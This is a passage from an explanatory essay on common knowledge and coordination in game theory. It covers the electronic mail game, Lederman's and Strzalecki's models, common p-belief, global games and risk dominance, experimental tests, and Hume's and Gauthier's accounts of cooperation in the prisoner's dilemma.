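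Lederman then showed that the conclusion no longer follows if the generals believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level, however high. His countermodel is a chain of possible situations. In the first, one general, North, attacks although he thinks the other, South, might not. In the second, both generals are rational and believe that both are attacking, but South can't rule out that North is the reckless general from the first. In the third, each believes that the other is rational, but North can't rule out that South has this doubt. Each further pair of situations raises the level of belief in rationality, and the generals can still attack without common belief that they are attacking.

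Lederman also built a model of this kind for the electronic mail game, and it works with our payoffs as well. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is impatient, meaning that she'll hunt stag once her computer has sent a single message. Suppose also that Ann will hunt stag after two messages even if she isn't impatient. If Ben's computer has sent one message, there is a 9/19 chance that Ann's has sent two, so that she will certainly hunt stag. There is a 10/19 chance that hers has sent only one, and then she will hunt stag if she is impatient. In total, the probability that she hunts stag is

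9/19 + 0.6 × 10/19 = 15/19,

or about 79%. This is above Ben's belief threshold, so he should hunt stag.

If Ann is rational but thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben has this doubt about her, then by the same calculation she should also hunt stag after two messages. Neither of them needs to doubt that the other is rational, as long as Ann thinks Ben might doubt that she is.

Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the physicist's assumption that objects are points with no size. The assumption simplifies the mathematics and often gives the right answer, but an engineer shouldn't conclude that bridges have no length. Similarly, he argues, the theorem doesn't show that people need common knowledge to coordinate. If the theorem implies that sensible people would never attack, we should reject one of its assumptions. He doesn't insist that this be common knowledge of rationality,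 since the proof also relies on other common beliefs.

*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) offers a way to keep the assumption. It treats common knowledge as something that ideally rational people share, and holds that theories about such people don't predict what actual people will do. Camerer's results would then not count against these theories, but the theories would be much less useful for understanding real hunters or generals.

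Lederman is right that rational people can coordinate without common knowledge of rationality. But doubts about the other person help only if they make that person seem more likely to cooperate. If Ben suspected that Ann was timid instead of impatient, he would have even less reason to hunt stag.

### Limited depth of reasoning

Strzalecki explains successful coordination by assuming that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead, as they do in Nagel's and Kneeland's experiments. In his main example, players at level 0 hunt stag regardless of the messages. Players at level 1 choose whatever is best if the other player is at level 0, and players at higher levels choose whatever is best given how likely they think the other player is to be at each lower level.

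Suppose Ann is at level 2 and her computer has sent one message. If Ben is at level 1 and received nothing, he will hunt hare, because there is probably no deer. If he is at level 0, he will hunt stag anyway. With our payoffs, Ann should hunt stag if she thinks there is at least a 52.5% chance that he is at level 0. So her choice depends on how sophisticated she is and how sophisticated she thinks he is.

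If each player thinks the other is exactly one level below them, the number of messages a player needs before taking the risk rises by about one for every two levels, so no single number is enough for everyone. But Strzalecki proved that if players at higher levels think it likely enough that the other is well below them, there can be an equilibrium in which everyone takes the risk after some fixed number of messages, whatever their level. With his payoffs, this remains true if fewer than a third of the players have no limit on their reasoning.

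The theory fits the early rounds of Camerer's experiment well. Strzalecki suggests that in later rounds, players may have learned that others were more sophisticated than they had thought, or learned to think further ahead themselves.

However, the result depends on what level-0 players do. Strzalecki accepts that if they always hunt hare, everyone else may too. His level-0 players have much the same role as Lederman's impatient hunter. In both models, sophisticated people can cooperate because they think that someone might cooperate without working through the argument, or that others might believe this. As with focal points, that belief has to come from experience.

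### Changing how people communicate

Rubinstein's result also depends on the automatic confirmations. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message if there is a deer, and Ben's never replies. If *e* is 0.1, Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that her message arrived, which is above her belief threshold. If it arrived, Ben knows that there is a deer and that Ann sent the message. So it is an equilibrium for Ann to hunt stag after sending it and for Ben to hunt stag after receiving it. When there is a deer, they hunt it together 90% of the time.

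Confirmations undermine this arrangement because a missing confirmation makes Ann less sure that Ben received her message. She starts out 90% sure that he will receive it, but if she expects a reply and doesn't get one, her confidence falls to 47%.

People who can choose whether to write are therefore in a different position from Ann and Ben. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) studies a version in which messages are voluntary and sending one lowers the sender's payoff. In one equilibrium, a player sends a single message to reveal the state of nature, and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. In another, they ignore messages altogether. Coordination is possible, but the players once again have to settle on one of several equilibria.

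A limit on the number of messages can have a similar effect. If the exchange always stops after Ben's computer confirms once, he can be 90% sure that his confirmation arrived. He and Ann can agree to hunt stag only if it arrives, although this plan would succeed just 81% of the time.

According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once. It may hold even if people choose whether to communicate. But *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (Coles and Shorrer, 2012) explains how having several channels can help. People can send the same message by different routes, or benefit when messages tend to arrive or fail together. For example, if Ann writes to Ben and a third hunter over the same cable and Ben gets the message, he can be fairly sure that the third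 hunter did too.

### When clocks don't match

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve even if every message is sure to arrive. In an example adapted from Halpern and Moses, Ann sends Ben a message at noon. Both know that messages arrive either immediately or exactly one minute after they are sent, but this one doesn't mention the time, and Ben doesn't know when she sent it.

| Time | What Ann has just come to know |
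|---|---|
| 12:01 | Ben has the message |
| 12:02 | Ben knows that she knows he has the message |
| 12:03 | Ben knows that she knows that he knows that she knows he has the message |

At 12:01, Ann can be sure that the message has arrived. But Ben may have only just received it, and for all he knows, she only just sent it. In that case he can't be sure until 12:02 that she knows he has it, so she can't be sure until 12:02 that he knows this. Each further minute adds another "Ben knows that she knows", but they never reach common knowledge.

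Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge, rather than the delay itself. If messages always took exactly one minute, it would become common knowledge at 12:01 that Ann had sent her 12:00 message. The same would happen if she wrote the time on it and she and the recipient had perfectly matched clocks.

Halpern and Moses traced the problem to a general feature of common knowledge. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so everyone's information has to change at the same moment for a fact to become common knowledge. Neither real computers nor people can guarantee exact simultaneity. The diners probably took in the cook's announcement a few thousandths of a second apart and couldn't know exactly how far apart. Strictly speaking, even his announcement never became common knowledge.

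This is hard to accept, since a few thousandths of a second made no difference to what the diners did. Halpern and Moses replied that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which people rarely need. They defined a weaker state in which everyone comes to know the fact within some short interval, knows that everyone will, and so on. That is enough when people only need to act within the same short interval. They also thought it could be safe to use a simplified model in which everyone hears an announcement at the same instant.

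### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, redefine common knowledge in terms of what each person knows when a particular event happens to them, rather than what everyone knows at a single moment. In their sense, a fact can be common knowledge between Ann as she sends a message and Ben as he receives it, even if he receives it hours later. As she sends it, she knows that he will know the fact when he receives it, that he will then know that she knew it when she sent it, and so on.

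Gonczarowski and Moses proved that the content of a message becomes common knowledge in this way exactly when, in every possible course of events, the message is either both sent and received or neither. They call this "co-occurrence". A letter by carrier pigeon meets the condition if pigeons always arrive, even if nobody can say when. The new definition agrees with the old one when nobody's knowledge changes over time. They also proved a version of Aumann's result about agreeing to disagree for the new definition.

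In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions will be favourable and sends an emissary to tell the other. The emissary is certain to arrive, but the trip takes between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. If they waited for common knowledge in the usual sense, they would miss their chance. But it is an equilibrium for the first general to start preparing when he sends the good news and for the second to start when he receives it. Under the new definition, the favourable conditions are common knowledge between them at those moments.

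The new definition convincingly answers the problem of mismatched clocks. Each general needed to be able to rely on the other when the time came to prepare, and the definition captures this without requiring them to know anything at the same instant.

Gonczarowski and Moses point out that it doesn't help Ann and Ben in the electronic mail game. Her computer might send a message that his never receives, so sending and receiving don't always occur together. The generals would have the same problem if their emissary might not arrive. But Gonczarowski and Moses note that if the loss from a failed attack is finite, the generals can replace knowledge at each level with a high enough probability.

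## How much shared confidence is enough

Two hunters don't need to be certain of anything. Ann should hunt stag if she thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that Ben will too. Instead of knowledge at every level, a probability of 3/4 at every level is enough. But this condition is stronger than it looks, and a little private doubt can keep it from being met.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with probability in the definition of common knowledge. A fact is common *p*-belief in a group if each member thinks it is at least *p* likely to be true, each thinks it at least *p* likely that all the others are this confident too, and so on through every level.

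Common *p*-belief can be tested without going through the levels one by one, much as Aumann's test does for common knowledge. Call an event *p*-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p* whenever it happens. Monderer and Samet proved that a fact is common *p*-belief exactly when a *p*-evident event has happened that leads everyone to give the fact a probability of at least *p*. This event has much the same role as Lewis's basis for common knowledge, except that people may have some doubt about whether it happened.

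A single email can create enough shared confidence. Suppose again that Ann's computer sends one message if there is a deer, that 10% of messages get lost, and that Ben's computer never replies. Let F be the event that there is a deer and the message arrived. When F happens, Ben is certain of it because he has the message, and Ann gives it a probability of 90%. F is therefore 0.9-evident, and it is common 0.9-belief that there is a deer, even though Ann never finds out whether Ben knows about the deer.

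Now suppose that each hunts stag whenever they think F is at least 75% likely. If F happens, both think it is at least that likely, so both hunt stag. Each can therefore be at least 75% confident that there is a deer and the other will come to hunt it, which makes hunting stag the best choice. The same argument works for any 3/4-evident event that happens only when there is a deer. More generally, Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that if each player would lose by being the only one to abandon an equilibrium, then common *p*-belief about the payoffs is enough to sustain it for some *p* below 1.

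But common *p*-belief doesn't guarantee cooperation. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, and it requires much less confidence, since hunting hare is the best choice for anyone who thinks there is at least a 1/4 chance that the other will do the same.

### Why many levels of near-certainty are not enough

In the electronic mail game, where the computers confirm every message, Ann and Ben can know far more than they would from a single email and still be worse off. After a thousand messages, both are certain that there is a deer, certain that the other is certain, and so on for hundreds of levels, but it is still not common 3/4-belief that there is a deer.

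Any event that happens only if there is a deer has a smallest number of messages at which it happens. At that number, one of the hunters has had no reply to the last message, or has received nothing at all. If one message in ten gets lost, that hunter believes with probability at least 10/19 that there was one message fewer, in which case the event didn't happen. The hunter therefore gives the event a probability of at most 9/19, or about 47%. So no such event is 3/4-evident, and by Monderer and Samet's result the deer can never be common 3/4-belief, however many messages arrive.

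The hunters are better off with a probability of 90% at every level than with certainty at the first few hundred levels and a probability below one half at the next. Doubt at that level about whether the other hunter will come causes doubt at the level below, and so on down to hunters who are certain about the deer.

### Payoffs seen with a small private error

This doubt can also arise when people see the same thing slightly differently, as Roman and Columba saw the sailboat's mast. To study such cases, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the global game, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. In its best-known example, Ann and Ben each decide whether to act or hold back. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Ben's are the same with the names swapped.

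| Ann's choice | Ben acts | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *t* | *t* − 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If Ann believes Ben will act with probability *p*, acting is worth *pt* + (1 − *p*)(*t* − 1) = *t* − 1 + *p* to her, so her belief threshold is 1 − *t*. If both could see *t* exactly, they would both act when it was above 1 and hold back when it was below 0, whatever they expected of each other. Between 0 and 1, they would have a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which both act and one in which both hold back.

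Suppose instead that each receives a private signal equal to *t* plus a small error, which is as likely to be positive as negative, and that they start with no idea what *t* is. Each one's best estimate of *t* is then their own signal.

Anyone whose signal is below 0 will hold back. If Ann's signal is exactly 0, Ben's is as likely to be below hers as above it, so there is at least an even chance that he will hold back. Acting is then worth at most −1/2 to her, and she should hold back too. So should anyone whose signal is only slightly above 0. But then someone whose signal is slightly higher still has to worry about them, and so the range in which people hold back keeps growing. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, starting from people whose signals are above 1 and who will certainly act. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first few steps are:

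| Step | Hold back if the signal is below | Act if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| After endlessly many | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two boundaries meet at 1/2 because that is the only cutoff at which a player is indifferent between acting and holding back. If Ann's signal is exactly at the cutoff, she thinks Ben's is equally likely to be higher, so that he will act, or lower, so that he will hold back. Acting is then worth ½*t* + ½(*t* − 1) = *t* − ½ to her on average, which equals the zero she would get from holding back only when *t* is 1/2. Smaller errors make the steps smaller but don't change where the boundaries meet. So even a very small error in what the players see reduces the game from two equilibria to one.

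Morris and Shin give a formula that shows how little the lower levels matter. Suppose both signals are 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006. Then both players are at least 99% sure that *t* is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that they are both this sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that *t* was above 0.2, both acting would be an equilibrium. But both hold back, because 0.4 is below the cutoff.

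Players can find the cutoff without going through all these steps. In a version with very many players, the payoff from acting is *t* − 1 plus the proportion of the others who act, and the cutoff is again 1/2. Morris and Shin point out that a player could find it by estimating *t* from her signal, treating every proportion from none to all as equally likely, and choosing the best action on that assumption. They offer this as a shortcut for predicting the outcome and accept that it isn't a faithful account of the reasoning.

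### The even-odds test

The cutoff suggests a simple test for any two-person coordination problem like the stag hunt, where both players face the same payoffs and each has two choices. The test is which choice is better for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to make either one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium in which both players make that choice "risk dominant". Van Damme and Carlsson proved that rational players reach the risk-dominant equilibrium as the private errors approach zero, and their result also covers two-person games with unequal payoffs.

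Cooperation fails this test in the stag hunt, because the belief threshold of 3/4 is above 1/2. Suppose Ann and Ben know that a stag is worth 4 to each of them, but each judges the value of a hare with a tiny private error. If a hare's value could be anything from below 0 to above 4, each will hunt stag only when a hare seems to be worth less than 2. When a hare is worth 3, both will hunt hare, even though both can tell that they would be better off hunting stag together.

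Morris and Shin describe a theorem that helps explain why the dividing line is 1/2. Morris proved it with Atsushi Kajii. If an event is very likely to happen, it is also very likely to be common 1/2-belief between two people, whatever private information each of them has. This isn't guaranteed for any higher *p*. In the global game, if *p* is more than 1/2, it is never common *p*-belief that *t* is above any particular number. An equilibrium can therefore survive private doubt if it needs only a little shared confidence, but it may not if it needs a lot.

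This result is discouraging because both players in the example would gain from acting together whenever *t* is above 0, but they do so only when it is above 1/2. Morris and Shin treat it as a benchmark for what happens when nothing else helps people cooperate. It could help, for instance, if Ann and Ben told each other their signals. If a player who holds back gains nothing when the other acts, it is an equilibrium for both to report honestly and act whenever their combined estimate of *t* is above 0. But if he gains even slightly, he will want to sound optimistic whatever he has seen. Aumann found the same problem with promises to hunt stag.

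### What public news changes

So far, Ann and Ben have had only private information about *t*. Now suppose they both hear a public report that *t* is about *y*, with an error whose standard deviation is *τ*. Each also receives a private signal, as before, with an error whose standard deviation is *σ*. Both errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Morris and Shin proved that the game has only one equilibrium, whatever the report says, if

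(*σ*²/*τ*⁴) × (*σ*² + *τ*²)/(*σ*² + 2*τ*²) ≤ 2π.

If the left-hand side is more than 2π, some reports will leave the players with several equilibria. To rule this out, private signals have to be precise compared with public news, and increasingly so the more precise the news is. If the public error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the private errors can be at most about 0.034. If the public error is ten times smaller, the private errors have to be about a hundred times smaller.

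Public news can restore several equilibria because it changes what a player at the cutoff believes about the other player. Suppose the public report of *t* is 0.5, and both *τ* and *σ* are 0.1. Ann's best estimate of *t* is then the average of the report and her signal. If her estimate is 0.1, she suspects that her signal is unusually low and is almost certain that Ben's estimate is higher than hers. So if Ben acts whenever his estimate is above roughly 0, Ann can safely do the same. But if her estimate is 0.9, she is almost certain that his is lower. So if he acts only when his estimate is above roughly 1, she should do the same. Both rules are equilibria, as is a cutoff of 1/2.

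Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news affects behaviour more than equally precise private news. Suppose *τ* and *σ* are both 0.5, which is imprecise enough to leave a single equilibrium. If the public report is 0.5, Ann acts when her private signal is above 0.5. If the report is 0.4, a private signal of 0.6 would bring her estimate of *t* back to 0.5, but she now needs a signal of about 0.94 before she will act. The lower report makes her slightly more pessimistic about *t* and also about whether Ben will act, because he heard the same report and knows that she did.

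Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce what everyone already knew. Traders who care about each other's reactions have good reason to respond more strongly to an announcement than its content alone would justify. Morris and Shin also suggest that a well-publicised investment in a run-down neighbourhood, such as a subsidised football stadium, could encourage other investors more than its direct benefits would. These explanations are plausible, but an announcement might also move a market because traders learn something from the bank's decision to make it.

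The precision condition makes the theory difficult to apply because it is hard to measure how precise people's private impressions are. Public information can also come from the players' own behaviour. In their 2007 slides, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin acknowledge the criticism that prices, which everyone can see, may act as a coordination device and bring back several equilibria.

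### What people do in experiments

The theory predicts that people who see the payoffs almost perfectly, but privately, should behave differently from people who see them publicly. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* and found only small differences. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. It involved 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions with 15 participants each.

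Participants chose between a safe option and a risky one 160 times, in 16 rounds of ten decisions. The safe option paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid a random amount between 10 and 90 if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. The larger the amount, the fewer people had to choose it. In 13 sessions everyone saw the exact amount, while in the other 12 each person saw a private number that could be up to 10 too high or too low.

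Nearly everyone soon followed a rule of choosing the risky option when the number they saw was above some threshold. The table compares their average thresholds in the last four rounds of each half with two predictions. The first is the lowest equilibrium threshold with public information, which is also the best one for the participants. The second is the only equilibrium threshold with private information.

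| Safe payoff | People needed when the risky option pays 50 | Best public equilibrium | Private equilibrium | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61 | 53 | 55 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66 | 53 | 57 |

As the theory predicts, people were more cautious when the safe option paid more, and usually when the risky option needed more participants. With private information and a safe payoff of 20, their threshold was close to the predicted one. But when the safe option paid 50, they took the risk much more readily than the theory predicts, even with private information.

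The game has many equilibria when information is public, yet Heinemann and colleagues found that thresholds varied about as much between groups with public information as between groups with private information. Within a group, public information helped people coordinate. In 24 of 26 half-sessions with public information, the risky option always failed below a certain amount and always succeeded above it, compared with 9 of 24 with private information. People with public information also took the risk at slightly lower amounts, which fits the idea that publicity encourages cooperation, but the effect was small.

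With public information, the participants behaved roughly as if each believed that every other person would take the risk with a probability of 2/3, which is more optimistic than even odds. Heinemann and colleagues chose this figure because it fitted their results, and they warn that it might not apply elsewhere. It would also be too low for cooperation in the stag hunt, which requires a probability of 3/4.

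Participants may have been this optimistic because they played with the same people throughout and learned after each round how many had taken the risk. But learning doesn't always help. Heinemann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which people settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium whether their information was public or private. In that game, the risk-dominant choice also had the best guaranteed payoff, so it may have appealed to people who were being careful.

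A later experiment contradicts the theory more directly. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of people's private information. As it became very precise, people came close to the efficient equilibrium, in which they cooperate whenever doing so benefits them both, instead of the risk-dominant one. Changes in precision also shifted their thresholds in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino suggest that people's feelings about how others will behave depend on how clear the situation is. If so, someone who sees clearly that cooperation would be mutually beneficial may become more confident that others will cooperate, whereas in the theory she would worry about tiny differences between their signals and her own.

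People may also misjudge how much weight to give their own information. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, compared a simple game with a version of the same task that people did alone. People acquired too much information in both, but relied too heavily on their private information only when another player was involved. This is surprising because a player who cares what someone else will do has an extra reason to pay attention to what they both know.

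In an experiment by Fehr and Heinemann, people saw random signals that had no bearing on the payoffs. Conspicuous public signals drew people away from the risk-dominant equilibrium, much as a focal point would. Private signals could do this too if they were similar enough from person to person, although in theory people should have ignored them.

Together, these experiments suggest that private doubt is less damaging than the theory implies, at least when people can learn from experience. The even-odds test is still useful as a warning. If cooperation fails the test, people need some positive reason to trust each other that they would not otherwise need.

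### Can the outcome depend on beliefs nobody could observe?

Even perfectly rational players need not choose the risk-dominant equilibrium if the details of their doubts change. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows this with two versions of the electronic mail game. Suppose *t* is actually 2/5, so the belief threshold is 3/5. Ann's computer sends a message only if *t* is 2/5, the computers confirm each other's messages, and half of all messages get lost.

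| If *t* had not been 2/5, it would have been | What someone who knew that would do | What everyone does when *t* is 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2/5 | Hold back, whatever the other does | Hold back |
| 6/5 | Act, whatever the other does | Act |

In both versions, a player who has sent a message and received no reply believes with probability 2/3 that the message was lost. In the first version, there is a case where holding back is certainly best, and this doubt makes holding back best in the next case too, and so on. In the second, the same process leads players to act. After a thousand messages, the first hundred orders of the players' beliefs about *t* are the same in both versions, yet everyone holds back in the first and acts in the second.

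Weinstein and Yildiz proved a much more general result. If a player could justify a choice by some consistent set of beliefs about what rational opponents will do, then we can make it the only choice she can justify by changing her beliefs of a very high order and hardly changing the lower ones. So unless we know exactly how people's doubts are structured, we can't safely predict that they will choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, or that they will choose the one that is best for everyone.

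Their argument also applies to van Damme and Carlsson's result. Suppose we add a public report and shrink both kinds of error together, in proportions that leave only one equilibrium. In a stag hunt where *t* is 1/4, an optimistic enough report will make both players act, even if their private signals are so precise that the report barely affects their estimates of *t*. With the proportions that Weinstein and Yildiz use, a report of 0.7 would be enough.

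However, a public report of 0.7 when *t* was really 1/4 would be a very large error. As the errors shrink, such a report becomes so improbable that the players could almost ignore it in advance. Both versions of the electronic mail game also rely on a substantial chance, one half, that *t* was something other than 2/5. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the actual payoffs were very likely from the start, small doubts can select the risk-dominant equilibrium in this game but not the other one. They are interested instead in cases where people simply hold certain beliefs, with no earlier stage at which everyone agreed on the probabilities.

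The theorem also assumes that each choice would be best under some possible payoffs, whatever the others did. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this is often too demanding, because it requires dropping every assumption about payoffs that the players might share. For example, if it is common knowledge that nobody would ever want to hunt stag alone, no chain of doubt can start from someone who would.

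The objection is most serious when predicting what perfect reasoners will do from the payoffs alone. It matters less when predicting what ordinary people will do, because they rarely hold beliefs about each other's beliefs more than a few levels deep.

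## Why cooperators must recognise each other when cheating pays

In a stag hunt, Ann will cooperate if she is confident enough that Ben will, but in a prisoner's dilemma no amount of confidence is enough. Two people can therefore fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when they fully understand the game and each other.

### Hume's two farmers

Hume gave an early example in *Of the obligation of promises*, another section of his *Treatise*. Two neighbouring farmers each need help with the harvest. Suppose Ben's corn is ripe today and Ann's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if she helped him today and he helped her tomorrow. But they have no affection for each other, and once Ben's corn is in, he would gain nothing by helping her. Ann foresees that he would leave her to work alone, so she doesn't help him, and he doesn't help her. Both lose their harvests, Hume writes, "for want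 of mutual confidence and security".

In Skyrms's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, each farmer gets 3 if both help and 2 if neither does. A farmer who receives help without returning it gets 4, and one who helps but receives no help gets 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ann can reach her conclusion knowing only that Ben is rational and knows the payoffs. She would still refuse to help if all of this became common knowledge.

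Ann would be better off knowing less. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *g* that Ben would repay her out of gratitude, and is sure that he won't help her if she doesn't help him. Helping is worth 3*g* + 1(1 − *g*) = 1 + 2*g* to her, and not helping is worth 2, so she should help if *g* is at least 1/2. But *g* is zero because she is certain that Ben is rational and selfish. Doubts about rationality could also make cooperation possible in the electronic mail game.

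Taking turns would have solved a stag hunt. If Ann takes up her post first and Ben can see her there, he will want to join her, so she can safely go first. This works because a stag hunter worries only about what the other will do. In Hume's example, Ann is entirely confident that Ben will cheat, so Hume's phrase about a lack of confidence is a little misleading.

### Making it worthwhile to return a favour

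Hume thought that people usually escape this problem, and he described two ways they do it. One is to keep dealing with each other. Ben returns Ann's help because he wants her help next year. Repeated dealings like these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms's example showed. The other way is to promise. Hume described a promise as a form of words by which a man exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. It binds him even if he secretly never meant to keep it, since the penalty depends on what he does. So Ann doesn't have to know whether Ben's promise is sincere, as long as she knows that he cares about his reputation.

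The size of the penalty matters. Suppose Ann and Ben choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector later loses an amount F, through a fine or a loss of trust.

| Ann's choice | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 − F | 2 |

If F is more than 1, joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but joint defection remains one too, so the game is a stag hunt. If Ann believes Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 1 + 2*p* to her and defecting is worth 2 + (2 − F)*p*. She therefore does better by cooperating only if *p* is above 1/F, her belief threshold. A penalty of 1.5 gives a threshold of 2/3, and a penalty of 10 gives 1/10. However large the penalty is, she still has to think there is some chance that Ben will cooperate.

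If everyone who defected were punished, whatever the other person had done, Ann would want to cooperate regardless of her beliefs. But people may be unwilling to punish someone who defected only to avoid being cheated.

Strangers who will meet only once, with nobody to enforce a promise, can't use either of Hume's remedies. They might still cooperate if some of them are disposed to cooperate with other cooperators and people can tell who the cooperators are.

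### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished straightforward maximisers from constrained maximisers. Straightforward maximisers always do what is best for themselves given what they expect of others. *Morals by Convention* describes constrained maximisation as a strategy of conditional cooperation, in which a person cooperates if she expects the others to do the same and expects them all to gain by it. We can call the two types defectors and conditional cooperators.

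Suppose a player gets 1 for exploiting someone, *u*₂ for joint cooperation, *u*₁ for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting 1 from each of Skyrms's payoffs and dividing by 3 puts them on this scale, with *u*₂ = 2/3 and *u*₁ = 1/3. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, the defector exploits her with probability *q*, and otherwise she recognises him as a defector and defects too.

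| Whom a conditional cooperator meets | Probability | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another cooperator, and they recognise each other | *rp* | *u*₂ |
| Another cooperator, and they don't | *r*(1 − *p*) | *u*₁ |
| A defector who exploits her | (1 − *r*)*q* | 0 |
| A defector she sees through | (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) | *u*₁ |

On average she gets

*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

A defector gets *u*₁ unless he meets a cooperator and exploits her, which gives him an average of

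*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

The cooperator does better when *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) is more than *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains from a victim with what two cooperators gain from each other. The second reflects what cooperators lose to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. With *u*₁ = 1/3, *u*₂ = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. For example, if cooperators recognise each other 60% of the time, defectors must exploit cooperators in fewer than 20% of the meetings between them.

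With these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*:

| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

A few cooperators among many defectors need to be extremely good at telling the two apart. Being more trusting may not help them, because it raises *q* as well as *p*.

The condition also sets a threshold for *r*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than a third of the population. So Ann should become a conditional cooperator if she expects enough others to be, and otherwise stay a defector. A population made up entirely of either type is stable. Gauthier's proposal turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem in which people choose what kind of person to be.

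Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation. But he thought Gauthier's argument might apply only to a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. That newcomer can treat *r*, the share of cooperators, as fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition, however, *r* depends on their choices, and each has to guess what the others will choose. Gauthier's condition is still correct, but it doesn't give rational people a reason to change if they are all defectors.

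### Why not just pretend?

The more familiar objection is that looking like a cooperator and then defecting brings an even higher payoff. If defectors could imitate cooperators perfectly, cooperators would trust them as readily as they trust each other, so *q* would be at least as high as *p*, and *p*/*q* would be at most 1. The condition would then fail, because exploiting someone has a higher payoff than joint cooperation, which alone makes the first term on the right greater than 1. Perfect mimics would therefore do better than cooperators whatever the payoffs and however many cooperators there are.

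Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a similar problem that biologists have considered. A single gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them altruistic towards anyone else who has one. But a mutant that had the beard without the altruism would receive help and give none. Howard doubted that green-beard genes existed in nature.

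One reply is that a disposition may be harder to fake than a visible marker such as a beard. Gauthier called people "transparent" if others could see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks humans are transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we are at least "translucent", because we often predict correctly what others will do. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they sometimes have to deliberate in public before they act. If imitation is possible but unreliable, Gauthier's condition specifies how accurately cooperators must recognise each other. Whether real people are that accurate is an empirical question, and their accuracy can change as cooperators get better at spotting cheats and cheats get better at hiding, since both gain by improving.

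Even a sincere cooperator has a reason to change her mind. Suppose Ben sees that Ann sincerely intends to cooperate, so he will cooperate too. She could now get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Gauthier replied that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt, so Ann has no reason to reconsider. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), no part of Gauthier's programme has met with more scepticism than the idea that rational people would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices. He also never specified how they would adopt one. This is a serious gap, because Ben should rely on Ann's disposition only if she can't set it aside when she chooses.

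The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided the difficulty by asking how to design an agent that would do well in a prisoner's dilemma against many kinds of opponents, rather than how a person should play the game. A computer program cannot depart from its strategy once its designer has finished it, and other programs can read its code.

### Programs that recognise their own text

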